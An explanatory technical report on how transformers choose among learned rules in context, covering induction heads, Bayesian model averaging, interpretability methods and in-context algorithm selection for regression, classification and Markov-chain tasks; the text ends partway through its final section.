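# How transformers choose among learned rules in context

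## What choosing a rule in context means

Most large language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that predicts text one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a single symbol. The network takes the tokens so far, called the prompt, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its computation, until these predictions fit a large body of text. The weights don't change after training, so any difference in how the network processes two prompts comes from the prompts.

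A trained network has learned many rules for continuing a text, and they can conflict. In the opening of the first Harry Potter novel, "Mrs" is followed twice by "Dursley" and then by "Potter". At the third "Mrs", a rule that copies whatever followed the word last time predicts "Dursley", while a rule that uses stored facts about the story, or the sense of the sentence, can predict "Potter". In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) tracked the prediction of this "Potter" through training and found that it got worse just when copying appeared.

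In this report, a rule is any procedure a model learned in training for predicting the next token. A model chooses a rule in context when it uses only the prompt, with its weights fixed, to select which learned rule to apply.

### Attention and the induction head

The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to the vector at each position, and researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Small feed-forward networks inside the layers (MLPs) process each position separately, and only attention moves information between positions.

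An attention head at position i computes a score e(i, j) for each position j up to and including i. The softmax function turns the scores into weights:

a(i, j) = exp(e(i, j)) / Σ exp(e(i, l)), with the sum over all positions l ≤ i.

The weights are positive and add up to one. A position that scores one unit higher than another gets about 2.72 times as much weight, and if it scores ten units higher, the other's weight is close to zero. The head reads from all positions in proportion to these weights and adds the result to the residual stream at i. It averages over the text when the scores are nearly equal and copies from a single position when one score is much higher than the rest. Each layer runs several heads in parallel. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still study, has 12 layers of 12 heads.

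The best-known circuit made of such heads is the induction head, which continues A B … A with B. It uses two heads in different layers. The earlier one, a previous-token head, writes into each position which token came just before it. The later one compares the current token, A, with what the earlier head wrote. Its score is high at the position after the first A, which holds B, so it copies B into the prediction. A single layer can't do this, because a head computes its score only from the contents of the two positions involved, and a position doesn't contain the identity of the preceding token until an earlier head has written it there. Olsson and colleagues tested this by changing the architecture so that each position's key, the vector a head matches against, could mix in the previous position's key. One-layer models with this change gained an ability to use context that ordinary one-layer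 models lack.

In models with two or more layers, the ability appears abruptly. Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. The difference rose from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 between roughly the 2.5 billionth and 5 billionth training tokens, and induction heads formed in the same window. (A nat is a unit of log-probability; one nat is a factor of 2.72 in probability.) In GPT-2, they also saw signs of a second mechanism for induction heads, which finds the earlier A, retrieves its position and moves one step forward.

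An induction head works for any A and B, including random tokens that never appeared together in training. But the head alone cannot detect when copying is wrong, as the "Mrs Potter" case shows.

### Selecting a known rule and estimating a new one

In-context learning usually means adapting to a task from examples in the prompt, and it covers two cases. In the first, the network learned the right approach in training and only has to identify it. *Selective Induction Heads* (D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion, 2025) calls this "in-context selection". In the second, the network must estimate something from the prompt that its weights do not contain.

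A coin experiment shows the difference between choosing between two rules and estimating a bias from a continuous range. In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) trained one small transformer on coins that came up "one" with probability 0.2 or 0.8, each equally often, and another on coins with every bias between 0 and 1. The first network has only two rules to choose from. After four ones in a row, the odds are 256 to 1 in favour of the 0.8 coin, and the best forecast of another one is just under 0.8. It stays below 0.8 however many ones follow. For the second network, the best forecast after the same four flips is 5/6, and it keeps rising with each further one. Both networks followed the ideal forecasts closely. On coins of bias 0.2 or 0.8, the first network's total loss over 256 predictions was 2.293 bits lower than the second's (a bit is about 0.69 nats). The calculated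 advantage of knowing that only two coins exist is 2.290 bits.

Ordinary induction heads belong on the estimating side. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues, 2026) studies sequences in which the next token depends on the last few tokens through a table of probabilities drawn afresh for each sequence. The two-layer circuit can count exact repeats of the current stretch and also give weight to earlier stretches that match it only in part, with more weight for a larger overlap. This helps when the full stretch is too rare to have occurred before.

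Feder and Urbanke also trained a network on three families of sequences at once, so it had to both identify the family and estimate the parameters within it from the same tokens. Researchers draw much the same distinction, between task retrieval and task learning, for networks that have memorised a set of random sequences.

### N-gram rules chosen with hindsight

In the coin experiments, the experimenter writes the list of rules. No such list exists for natural language, so *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) builds one from the training data. An N-gram is a run of N tokens, and an N-gram rule predicts the next token from how often each token followed a given stretch of text in training. For each of the last seven tokens, Nguyen's rules either keep the token, drop it, or replace it with a wildcard. After "the tired dog", one rule predicts from what followed that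 exact phrase in training, and another from what followed "the", any word, and "dog". This gives 378 distinct rules.

At each position of a held-out text, Nguyen compared the model's probabilities with those of every rule and selected the closest rule. On TinyStories, a corpus of simple children's stories, that rule's top choice matched the top choice of a 160-million-parameter transformer 79% of the time. On Wikipedia, with a 1.4-billion-parameter model, the two matched 68% of the time. The TinyStories model's own top choice matched the actual next word less often than it matched the selected rule's, at 69.6%.

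A big enough set of rules could reach a high score trivially. If it had one rule for each word in the vocabulary, some rule would always predict the right top choice. So Nguyen also measured the distance between whole distributions, on a scale from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. This distance fell from 0.738 with one token of context to 0.274 with seven, which such crude rules could not achieve.

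Nguyen's result does not explain how the model selects a rule, because the procedure uses the model's answer to find the rule. The procedure cannot predict from the prompt alone which of the 378 rules will fit. In a footnote, Nguyen calls the result a description of the model's predictions and reserves "explanation" for an account that could predict the rule in advance.

Among the plain rules, which keep an unbroken run of the latest tokens, the best rule chosen with hindsight matches the TinyStories model's top token 65.6% of the time. A policy fixed in advance, which draws on the same rules but always uses the longest run that occurs in the training data, matches it 56.7% of the time. On Wikipedia the gap is also about nine points. Part of the gap presumably comes from cases in which the model relied on a shorter run than the longest one available, but part may be luck, since the best of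 several guesses beats a single guess even when the model follows none of the rules. The counts alone cannot separate the two, and D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion cite this open question as a reason for their own work on artificial data.

N-gram rules probably fit larger models less well. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) compared models' next-token predictions with scores from a five-token model of Wikipedia. The correlation fell from 0.57 for a 70-million-parameter model to 0.44 for a 2.8-billion-parameter model. Nguyen's comparison covered a narrower range of sizes and gave mixed results.

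### Bayes' rule as the yardstick

On artificial data one can compute what a perfect selector would do. Suppose that a known set of rules produces all the texts, and that rule k produces a share P(k) of them, its prior probability. The likelihood P(x | k) is the product of the probabilities that rule k gave to the successive tokens of the text x. Bayes' rule turns these into the posterior, the probability of each rule after the text:

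P(k | x) = P(x | k) P(k) / Σ P(x | m) P(m), with the sum over all rules m.

Bayesian model averaging then predicts with all the rules at once, each weighted by its posterior:

P(next | x) = Σ P(k | x) P(next | x, k), with the sum over all rules k.

If the texts come from these rules in these proportions, no predictor given the same tokens has a lower expected log loss. Expected log loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual next token.

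A small version of the set-up of D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion illustrates the arithmetic. The sequences are Markov chains, random sequences in which each token depends only on the token a fixed number of steps back. That number is the lag, and it is equally likely to be 1 or 2. Each token is either A or B. It repeats the earlier token with probability 0.9 and switches to the other letter with probability 0.1. The first two tokens are chosen at random, so they carry no evidence about the lag.

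After A B A, the third token is a switch under lag 1 (probability 0.1) and a repeat under lag 2 (probability 0.9), so the posterior on lag 2 is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.9. For the fourth token, lag 2 gives B a probability of 0.9 and lag 1 gives it 0.1. Weighting these by the posterior gives 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If the alternation continues, the probabilities change as follows.

| Prompt | Likelihood after the first two tokens, lag 1 | The same, lag 2 | Posterior on lag 2 | Probability that the alternation continues |
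|---|---|---|---|---|
| A B | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A B A | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.82 |
| A B A B | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.988 | 0.890 |
| A B A B A B | 0.0001 | 0.6561 | 0.9998 | 0.8999 |

By the last row the odds are 6,561 to 1, so averaging is practically the same as picking lag 2. The forecast still goes no higher than 0.9 because the chain itself is noisy. The difference between averaging and picking matters slightly more early on. After A B A, a predictor that committed to lag 2 would have a loss on the next token about 0.03 nats higher, on average, than one that averaged.

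A new token changes the odds between the two lags only when the two tokens before it differ, because otherwise both lags give the same prediction. In a long lag-2 sequence, neighbouring tokens differ half the time, so each new token adds 0.88 nats on average to the log-odds in favour of the true lag. In a lag-1 sequence, they differ only a tenth of the time, and the average gain is 0.18 nats. A perfect selector therefore needs about five times as much text to recognise lag 1 as to recognise lag 2. In both cases, the evidence grows in proportion to the length of the text, and the posterior converges on the lag with the highest likelihood.

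Logarithms turn the product of probabilities into a sum, so each rule's score can be a running total of log-probabilities. Adding the logarithm of the prior to each total and applying a softmax across the rules gives exactly the posterior. A transformer has both operations available, since attention can average over positions and sets its weights with a softmax. D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion call a circuit a "selective induction head" if it scores the lags in roughly this way and copies from the position at the highest-scoring lag.

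Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, applied the same formula to language models. On their account, every training document has a hidden concept, such as the pattern of a short biography, which moves from name to nationality to occupation. To continue the document coherently, a model must infer the concept from the text so far. A prompt that lists "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" before "Marie Curie was" requires the same inference. The posterior concentrates on the concept that makes "Polish" likely, so averaging over all the concepts in effect selects that one.

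Such a prompt is odd text, since no biography jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", and most of the proof deals with this mismatch. After n examples, the likelihood of a rival concept relative to the right one is exp(n · r), where r is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. Xie and colleagues showed that if each example provides more evidence against the rival than the error the unnatural joins between examples can introduce, r tends to a negative number and the rival's relative likelihood goes to zero. Longer examples make this condition easier to meet. The proof assumes that the model has fitted its training distribution perfectly and that the prompt's concept was among those in training.

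They then trained small networks on about ten million tokens of artificial text generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples in the prompt, but stayed flat when the training text came from only one concept. The networks also failed on prompts from concepts absent from training, as expected if they select among learned concepts. Other results fit the theory less well. The theory treats the examples as almost independent pieces of evidence, but reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points.

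Later experiments measured how closely transformers can match Bayesian predictions. In Feder and Urbanke's three-family mixture, a four-layer transformer's forecast differed from the posterior-weighted forecast by at most 0.005 bits after four tokens. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) reports that a transformer trained on a mixture of task families was practically indistinguishable from the Bayesian mixture after three or four examples.

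For language models, the claim is much harder to test. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) points out that nobody knows the true posterior for a natural-language task, so good predictions there cannot distinguish Bayesian computation from learned shortcuts. Even on artificial data, Feder and Urbanke warn, "Agreement in loss does not establish posterior computation." There is also evidence against the claim for language models. If the order of the examples carries no information, a Bayesian's current forecast must equal the average of the forecasts it would make after one more observation. This is called the martingale property. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites work that found that language models violate it and concluded that their in-context learning is not Bayesian.

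### What counts as evidence for a mechanism

To learn how a network selects a rule, researchers have to look inside it or interfere with it, and the methods for doing so differ in what they can prove. *Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026) audited ten papers that made causal claims about the insides of networks. None had a section stating the assumptions under which its measurements would support its claims.

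The most exact kind of evidence is a construction, in which a researcher writes down weights by hand and proves what they compute. D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion did this for a three-layer transformer without MLPs. A construction proves that the architecture can carry out an algorithm, but not that training arrives at it, because quite different weights may produce the same predictions. They therefore compared attention maps, which show how strongly each head attends to each position, and found the same patterns in trained networks as in their construction. This match rules out many alternatives, but it doesn't establish what a head copies from the positions it attends to or whether later layers use it.

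Ablation means removing a component's output, often by replacing it with its average, and measuring how performance changes. In small attention-only models, Olsson and colleagues found that removing the induction heads eliminated almost all of the benefit from context. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar result for language models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. Removing induction heads reduced their performance on artificial token sequences to chance, while removing the same number of other heads did little harm.

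On ordinary tasks, the effect of ablating induction heads depends on how success is measured and which other heads are left in place. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) ablated heads in twelve language models that had ten worked examples in the prompt. Removing induction heads at first seemed to hurt accuracy, but those heads also tended to score high as function-vector heads, whose outputs encode the task that the examples call for. When Yin and Steinhardt kept the strongest function-vector heads, removing induction heads from models above one billion parameters hurt accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Olsson and colleagues had instead measured how much better a model predicts late tokens than early ones. By that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in all but the smallest models.

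Activation patching overwrites some of a network's internal values during one run with values saved from a run on a different input (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). Suppose one prompt points to lag 1 and another to lag 2. If copying a single head's output from the second run into the first makes the network predict by lag 2, that output is sufficient to change the choice, but it may not be necessary. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that several components can contribute to a choice so that patching any one of them changes it, but removing (ablating) any one does not. In that case, ablating them one at a time would make each component look dispensable.

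Patching one place at a time can also miss how components depend on each other. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) showed that single patches cannot, in general, establish whether a head's measured effect stays the same once an earlier head has changed. The remedy is to change both heads together. When they did this for one pair of heads in a well-studied GPT-2 small circuit, the effect moved by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run, so the single-patch measurement was nearly right for that pair. A patch that touches only some directions of the residual stream can also change behaviour through a dormant pathway, a route that the network does not normally use. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reviews this finding by Makelov and colleagues.

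In steering, researchers add a chosen direction to the residual stream and check whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. If adding a "lag 2" direction turned lag-1 predictions into lag-2 predictions on many prompts, that would be good evidence that the direction can control the choice, but weaker evidence that the network relies on it without the intervention. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists likely reasons why steering often works poorly. The direction may be entangled with other features. The right strength may also vary from prompt to prompt, since adding too little of the direction leaves behaviour unchanged and adding too much produces internal values that never occur with ordinary text.

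## Choosing a fitting method for regression and classification examples

A learned rule can be a whole method for fitting a model to data. Suppose a prompt lists pairs of an input x and an output y, and ends with a new input whose output the network has to predict. All the pairs in one prompt come from the same source, but the source changes from prompt to prompt, so the network must estimate it from the pairs. The network may also have to choose an estimation method, because the best method for clean data differs from the best one for noisy data, and a method for numerical outputs suits yes-or-no labels poorly.

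*Transformers as Statisticians* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2023) calls this choice in-context algorithm selection. The researchers constructed two mechanisms by which a transformer could make the choice, and trained transformers to see whether the behaviour appears.

Most of their sources are linear. The input is a list of d numbers, and the output is a weighted sum of them, usually with random noise added: y = w·x + noise. Least squares finds the weights w with the smallest total squared error on the examples. When examples are few and noisy, it fits the noise too. Ridge regression counters this with a penalty on large weights. It minimises

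(1/2N) Σ (w·x_i − y_i)² + (λ/2)‖w‖²,

where N is the number of examples and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the true weights come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/d, and the noise has standard deviation σ, then ridge regression with λ = dσ²/N gives the lowest expected squared error that any method can reach. For 20 inputs and 40 examples, the right λ is 0.005 when σ is 0.1 and 0.125 when σ is 0.5. A network that meets both noise levels therefore needs two penalties that differ by a factor of 25, and only the examples themselves indicate which one applies.

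### Fitting first and validating afterwards

Statisticians often choose a penalty by setting some examples aside. They fit a model to the rest with each candidate penalty and keep the penalty whose model best predicts the held-out examples. Bai and colleagues proved that a transformer can do this in a single pass over the prompt. They call the mechanism post-ICL (in-context learning) validation.

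This construction fits the weights w by gradient descent, which improves them in small steps. Each attention layer carries out one step by computing the current errors on all the training examples and correcting the estimate of w stored at every position. For ridge regression, the number of layers needed grows only with the logarithm of the required accuracy. Different heads can run fits with different penalties in parallel, so adding candidates requires wider layers but not more of them.

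Three further layers make the choice (Proposition 15). Every example carries a tag that marks it for training or for validation, and an attention layer uses the tag to average each candidate's error over the validation examples alone. Feed-forward layers then compare these averages. If candidate k has validation error E_k, they compute

c_k = Σ max(E_k − E_l, 0), with the sum over all other candidates l,

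u_k = max(1 − c_k / γ, 0).

The quantity c_k sums the differences in validation error between candidate k and each candidate with a lower error, so it is zero for the best one. A last attention layer turns the values u_k into weights that add up to one. It assigns weight to the candidates in a fixed order, giving each the smaller of u_k and the weight left. The best candidate has u_k = 1, so it receives all the remaining weight. The output is the weighted average of the candidates' predictions, and only candidates with a validation error within a fixed tolerance γ of the lowest can contribute.

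As a small example, let each input be a single number and let the candidate penalties λ be 0, 0.5 and 2. The training examples are (1, 2) and (−1, −1), and the validation examples are (1, 0.9) and (−1, −0.8). With one input, the ridge solution is the average of xy divided by the sum of λ and the average of x², which here is 1.5 / (1 + λ).

| Penalty λ | Fitted weight | Mean squared validation error | c | Prediction for x = 2 |
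|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 0.425 | 0.7 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.025 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.1 | 1 |

With a tolerance of 0.05, only the middle candidate gets any weight, and the network predicts 2. With a tolerance of 0.2, the candidate with λ = 2 can also get weight, since its u is now 0.5, and the prediction depends on the order of the list. In the table's order, the middle candidate gets the full weight first, and the prediction stays at 2. If the list ran from the strongest penalty to the weakest, the two candidates would share the weight equally, and the prediction would be 1.5. Bayesian weights would not depend on the order.

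The construction guarantees that its expected error exceeds the best candidate's by at most the tolerance plus an amount that depends on how much the validation errors differ from the true ones. Theorem 16 applies this to ridge regression with K penalties, for which the network needs a number of heads proportional to K. The same mechanism can choose a link function, the curve that turns a weighted sum into a prediction.

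For data with K possible noise levels, the ideal predictor is a mixture of K ridge regressions whose weights depend on the examples in a complicated way. The construction comes close to the ideal error without computing this mixture, with an excess of order (log K / N)^(1/3) when the numbers of examples and inputs are both large (Theorem 17). It also approaches the best error for each noise level separately. This makes sense because the ideal mixture nearly reduces to a single ridge fit on a long prompt. But halving the bound on the excess error takes eight times as many examples. The final fit also uses only the training part of the prompt, so the examples held back for validation never improve the regression weights.

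### Testing the data before fitting

In the other construction, pre-ICL testing, the network checks a property of the data before it fits anything. The example in Bai and colleagues is a check for binary labels. A label scores 1 if it is exactly 0 or 1, and 0 if it lies further than a small margin from both, with a straight-line transition in between. One attention layer with six heads can compute the average score over the prompt. A further layer turns this average into a gate g, which is 1 when every label is binary and 0 when the average is one half or less. The network then outputs

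g · (logistic regression's prediction) + (1 − g) · (least squares' prediction).

Logistic regression is the standard method for yes-or-no labels and predicts the probability of a yes. The transformer runs the regression and logistic fits in parallel, and the gate determines which one reaches the output. If eight of ten labels were 0 or 1 and the other two were far from both values, g would be 0.6 and the output would be a blend of the two fits. For ordinary numerical outputs, the chance that the gate opens wrongly falls exponentially with the number of examples.

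Bai and colleagues also constructed a test of how strongly the inputs and outputs correlate. A network could use this test to limit its predictions to cases where the signal stands out from the noise.

A test of this kind needs no held-out examples and no comparison of errors, but it works only if some simple property separates the cases and whoever sets the weights knows that property. Validation works for any set of candidates whose predictions a network can score, but the network has to run every candidate and hold out part of the data.

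### What the trained networks did

The theorems show that suitable weights exist. To see what training produces, Bai and colleagues trained 12-layer transformers with eight heads per layer for 300,000 steps on freshly generated prompts, with 20 numbers in each input. They trained one kind of network on a mixture of linear data with noise levels 0.1 and 0.5, and another on a mixture of noiseless linear regression and linear classification, where the classification label gives only the sign of w·x. For comparison, they also trained networks on each task alone and ran standard statistical methods on the same prompts. Each evaluation used 6,400 new prompts.

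They ran these experiments on two architectures. The first, which they also used in the proofs, lets every position attend to every other and replaces the softmax with ReLU, a simpler function that sets negative values to zero. The second was a standard GPT-2, which processes its input from left to right and makes a prediction after every example.

On the noise mixture, a single network came close to the best possible error at both noise levels. After 20 examples, GPT-2 beat ridge regression with any fixed penalty from 0.005 to 0.125, since a penalty that suits one noise level reduces accuracy at the other. Networks trained on a single noise level did well at that level but worse at the other. On the mixture of regression and classification, one network roughly matched least squares on regression and logistic regression on classification, and GPT-2 did so at every length up to 40 examples.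 These results are good evidence that the trained networks adapt their method to the prompt, because no fixed method among those compared was as good on both tasks.

One of the single-task results shows how far training can fall short of what a transformer can do in theory. When only three of the 20 true weights were non-zero, the best standard method was the Lasso, which uses a penalty that pushes small weights to exactly zero. Bai and colleagues proved that a transformer can run the Lasso, but a transformer trained on prediction error alone did not even beat least squares. They had to add a second objective that rewarded the network for representing the true weights in its second-to-last layer, and train it for two million steps. The network then beat least squares and matched the Lasso at some penalty settings, but not at the best one.

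They also proved that, with enough training prompts, the network with the lowest average training loss comes close to the ideal error on the noise mixture (Theorem 23). This assumes that training finds that network, which no one can guarantee for a real optimiser. The theorem also concerns only the size of the errors, so it doesn't show whether the trained network validates. A network that computed the Bayesian average directly would do at least as well on average.

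The design of the experiments makes a literal copy of the validation circuit unlikely, at least in the first architecture. The construction uses tags to divide the examples into training and validation parts, but the trained network's tokens held only the 20 input numbers and the output, with no room for tags. Every position could attend to every other, so the network also could not use the order of the examples and could split them only by their values. GPT-2 had no position codes, but its left-to-right attention reveals order, so it could still split the examples by position.

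### Inside and outside the training mixture

Bai and colleagues mixed closely related tasks. Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, used a wider range of functions and also tested functions from outside the mixture. Their main network had 9.5 million parameters and trained on about a billion prompts without noise. They used four classes of function:

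- dense linear functions, in which all 20 inputs count;
- sparse linear functions, in which only two of the 20 do;
- small two-layer neural networks with ReLU units;
- sine-type waves of a single input, with random height and frequency.

Each mixture combined two classes, such as dense and sparse linear functions, and the prompts did not indicate which class applied. Recognising sparsity helps because 16 examples can be enough to determine a sparse function but not a dense one with 20 unknown weights. The network trained on an equal mixture did about as well on each class as a network trained on that class alone. Its small deficits shrank quickly with more examples, and mixtures of dense linear functions and neural networks gave similar results. Yadlowsky and colleagues conclude that choosing between well-represented classes causes almost no loss of accuracy.

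The ability depended partly on network size. Networks of 0.2 and 1.2 million parameters did clearly worse than the largest one on sparse prompts, but only the smallest did worse on dense prompts.

They then varied the number of non-zero weights between the two extremes used in training. For very sparse or very dense functions, the mixture network's predictions nearly coincided with those of the matching single-class network. Around four non-zero weights, they lay between the two, so the network was not switching from one class to the other. Exact Bayesian averaging would not blend the classes here. The data contain no noise, and a function with two non-zero weights has zero probability of reproducing 16 outputs generated with four, so the exact posterior would rule out the sparse class. The network does not fully rule it out, which may help on functions that neither class describes well.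 At every level of sparsity, the network did about as well as the better of the two single-class networks.

This blending did not carry over to other classes. A network trained on straight lines and waves could fit either one alone. When Yadlowsky and colleagues gave it the sum of a line and a wave, it did reasonably well if one part dominated but made erratic predictions if both mattered. They also tested waves of unusual frequency. The training frequencies averaged 1, and only about 100 of the billion training functions had frequencies below 0.01 or above 5. The network handled moderately rare frequencies, but its predictions failed as the frequencies became extreme.

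These networks read numbers directly, while language models work with tokens. When Yadlowsky and colleagues divided the numbers into bins and treated each bin as a token, training barely reduced the loss. They do not report testing whether a token-based network can make the same choice.

### Which trained class takes over on unfamiliar functions

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, studied what trained networks do when no function class from their training fits the prompt. They first trained separate GPT-2 models on linear functions, on quadratic functions (weighted sums of the squared inputs) and on two-layer ReLU networks, and tested each model on the other two classes.

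Each model kept fitting the class of functions it was trained on. Given enough examples from a quadratic function, for instance, the linear model's error approached that of an ordinary linear model fitted to the same examples by gradient descent. The linear and quadratic models also had a sharp peak in error when the prompt held exactly 20 examples, the same as the number of weights to fit. Least squares has the same peak because with 20 weights it can match all 20 examples exactly, but it distorts the weights to do so when the true function lies outside the class. This shared peak is better evidence for a linear fit than similar average errors would be. Training on up to a million different linear functions did not help a model with quadratic functions or neural networks.

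But the resemblance to least squares has limits. The survey *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) describes experiments in which transformers trained to do least squares in context failed when the prompt distribution shifted. Their errors followed features of the training distribution, which would not affect a genuine least-squares procedure. The match may have held in Wang and colleagues' test because the inputs kept their usual distribution even though the function changed.

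Wang and colleagues next trained a model on all three classes together and tested it on four unfamiliar ones: square-root functions, cubic functions, sums of linear and quadratic functions, and neural networks with sigmoid (S-shaped) units instead of ReLUs. On each, it did about as well as the best single-class model, which was always the one trained on ReLU networks. This fits their claim that the model favors the class with the lowest error on the prompt. But a model that fell back on its most flexible class for any unfamiliar data would have produced the same result, because the same class was best in all four tests.

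Their theory names two factors that decide the choice. It builds on earlier work by Lin and Lee, in which the training tasks form clusters, each with a typical weight vector and a typical centre for the inputs. For two clusters α and β, the ideal predictor's weights after the prompt have the ratio

(π_α / π_β) · exp(Ψ_μ + Ψ_w).

Here π_α and π_β are the clusters' shares of the training data. Ψ_μ measures how much closer the prompt's inputs are to cluster α's inputs than to cluster β's, and Ψ_w measures how much better cluster α explains the prompt's outputs than cluster β does.

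For a long prompt, the input term approaches

Ψ_μ = (‖μ_β − μ*‖² − ‖μ_α − μ*‖²) / (2σ_μ²),

where μ* is the centre of the prompt's inputs, μ_α and μ_β are the clusters' typical centres and σ_μ is the spread of individual tasks around them. If the prompt's centre lies one unit from α's and two units from β's, and the spread is 1, the term is 1.5 nats. This multiplies the odds in favour of α by about 4.5. Unlike the evidence between two fixed lags, it stops growing as examples accumulate, because each cluster contains tasks with many different centres and either could have produced the prompt.

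Wang and colleagues prove that the output term favours the cluster whose typical weights have the lower squared error on the examples. Their proof relies on strong assumptions, one of which is that a matrix formed from each single input has no eigenvalue below 1. Taken literally, this is impossible when an input has more than one number, because the matrix then always has an eigenvalue of zero. The theorem is therefore weak support for the claim that the output term behaves this way in general.

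They checked both factors numerically, with three-number inputs, four clusters and a neural network as the unfamiliar function. Clusters with lower error received more weight when all clusters had the same inputs, and clusters with closer inputs received more weight when the errors were nearly equal. These weights come from the formula for the ideal predictor, so they don't show how a trained transformer weighs the two factors. The GPT-2 experiments used one input distribution for all function classes, so they didn't test the effect of the inputs.

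To test language models, Wang and colleagues wrote sentences that could be classified by sentiment, subject or location. They replaced the labels with meaningless strings, so only the examples revealed the criterion. With more examples, the model's predictions came to match the intended criterion much better than the other two. All three are familiar ways to sort sentences, so this is a choice among known rules.

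Models did worse with unfamiliar rules. One test assigned each word one of ten labels, using a random linear function of the numerical vector that represents the word in Llama-3-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters. The model's accuracy stayed close to the 10% expected from guessing. It did far better when the same word-label pairs recurred in the prompt and it could copy the answer. A small GPT-2 learned a similar task when trained on it, which suggests that the main obstacle for Llama was unfamiliarity. In another test, the answers in the examples were spelled backwards, such as the reversed French translation of an English word. Llama-3-8B tended to reverse the English word instead, which Wang and colleagues regard as the more common operation.

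### The search for either mechanism inside trained networks

As of December 2026, no published work appears to have found post-ICL validation or pre-ICL testing inside a trained transformer. Bai and colleagues left the internal workings of their networks to future research, and Yadlowsky and colleagues set aside the question of mechanism. Wang and colleagues point out that a network could select methods without using anything like Bai and colleagues' weights.

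The closest result concerns a different kind of statistical test. Chaudhry and Gadkari (2026), in *Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers to decide which of two random sources had produced a new point, given labelled examples from both. The optimal decision uses the likelihood ratio, the probability of the point under one source divided by its probability under the other. In one task, the sources had different centres, and the ratio depends on a weighted sum of the point's coordinates. In the other, the sources shared a centre but had different spreads, and the ratio depends on the point's squared distance from that centre.

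On the task with different spreads, the network reached 83.0% accuracy, compared with 84.0% for a procedure that was given the true sources. Its outputs ranked the points almost exactly as the likelihood ratio does, with a rank correlation of 0.98. On the task with different centres, it reached 78.3%, compared with 84.6%. When Chaudhry and Gadkari shifted the centres much further than in training, the correlation between its outputs and the true log-ratio fell from 0.86 to 0.57, so the network had learned an approximation that works near its training data.

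Chaudhry and Gadkari also looked at where in the network the answer forms. For sources with different centres, the outputs of several first-layer heads already pointed toward the final decision. For sources with different spreads, the first layer contributed little, and the answer appeared only at the end. They suggest that the network adds up early votes from these heads in the first case and computes squared distances before deciding in the second. They acknowledge that this evidence is correlational, since they did not intervene on the heads. The likelihood ratio here also determines the label of one point, whereas pre-ICL testing would need a signal that determines which fitting method to apply to the whole prompt.

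*Technical Debt in In-Context Learning* (2025) compares transformers' predictions with Bayesian averaging and with explicit criteria for choosing a model. *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (2026) tests whether the class probabilities implied by a transformer's predictions track the Bayesian ones. These comparisons don't locate the circuit that makes the choice.

Experiments on a network's internals could distinguish between the candidates. If the network tests the noise level first, a direction in its residual stream should encode an estimate of the noise before the fit is complete. Patching in that estimate from a noisier prompt should then make the network fit the original examples with a stronger penalty. If the network instead validates on a fixed part of the prompt, moving examples between that part and the rest should change its prediction in a way that exact Bayesian averaging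 would not.

A left-to-right network could also score its candidates without setting any examples aside. At each example, every candidate would predict the output from the earlier examples and be scored on that prediction before using the new pair for fitting. If each candidate gives proper Bayesian predictions within its own class and the score is the log-probability of the actual output, the running total of its scores is exactly the log-likelihood needed for Bayes' rule.

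## Preferring the simpler rule when two rules fit

When one rule contains another as a special case, the more general rule always fits the prompt at least as well. For example, the next token in a Markov chain of order 1 depends only on the current token, while in a chain of order 3 it depends on the last three. An order-3 table can reproduce any order-1 chain by giving the same probabilities to all histories that end in the same token. A network that chose rules by fit alone would therefore never use the simpler one, and its predictions would suffer because a larger table has more entries to estimate from the same text.

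In *In-Context Occam's Razor*, Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025) tested what transformers do when two rules fit. They trained small networks on sequences from random Markov chains over three tokens, half of order 1 and half of order 3. Each sequence had its own random transition table and no marker of its order. They then gave the network new sequences and compared its next-token predictions with bigram and tetragram statistics computed from the prompt. Bigram statistics give the share of times each token followed the current one, and tetragram statistics give the share of times each token followed the last three. They measured the distance between the predictions and each set of statistics with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical.

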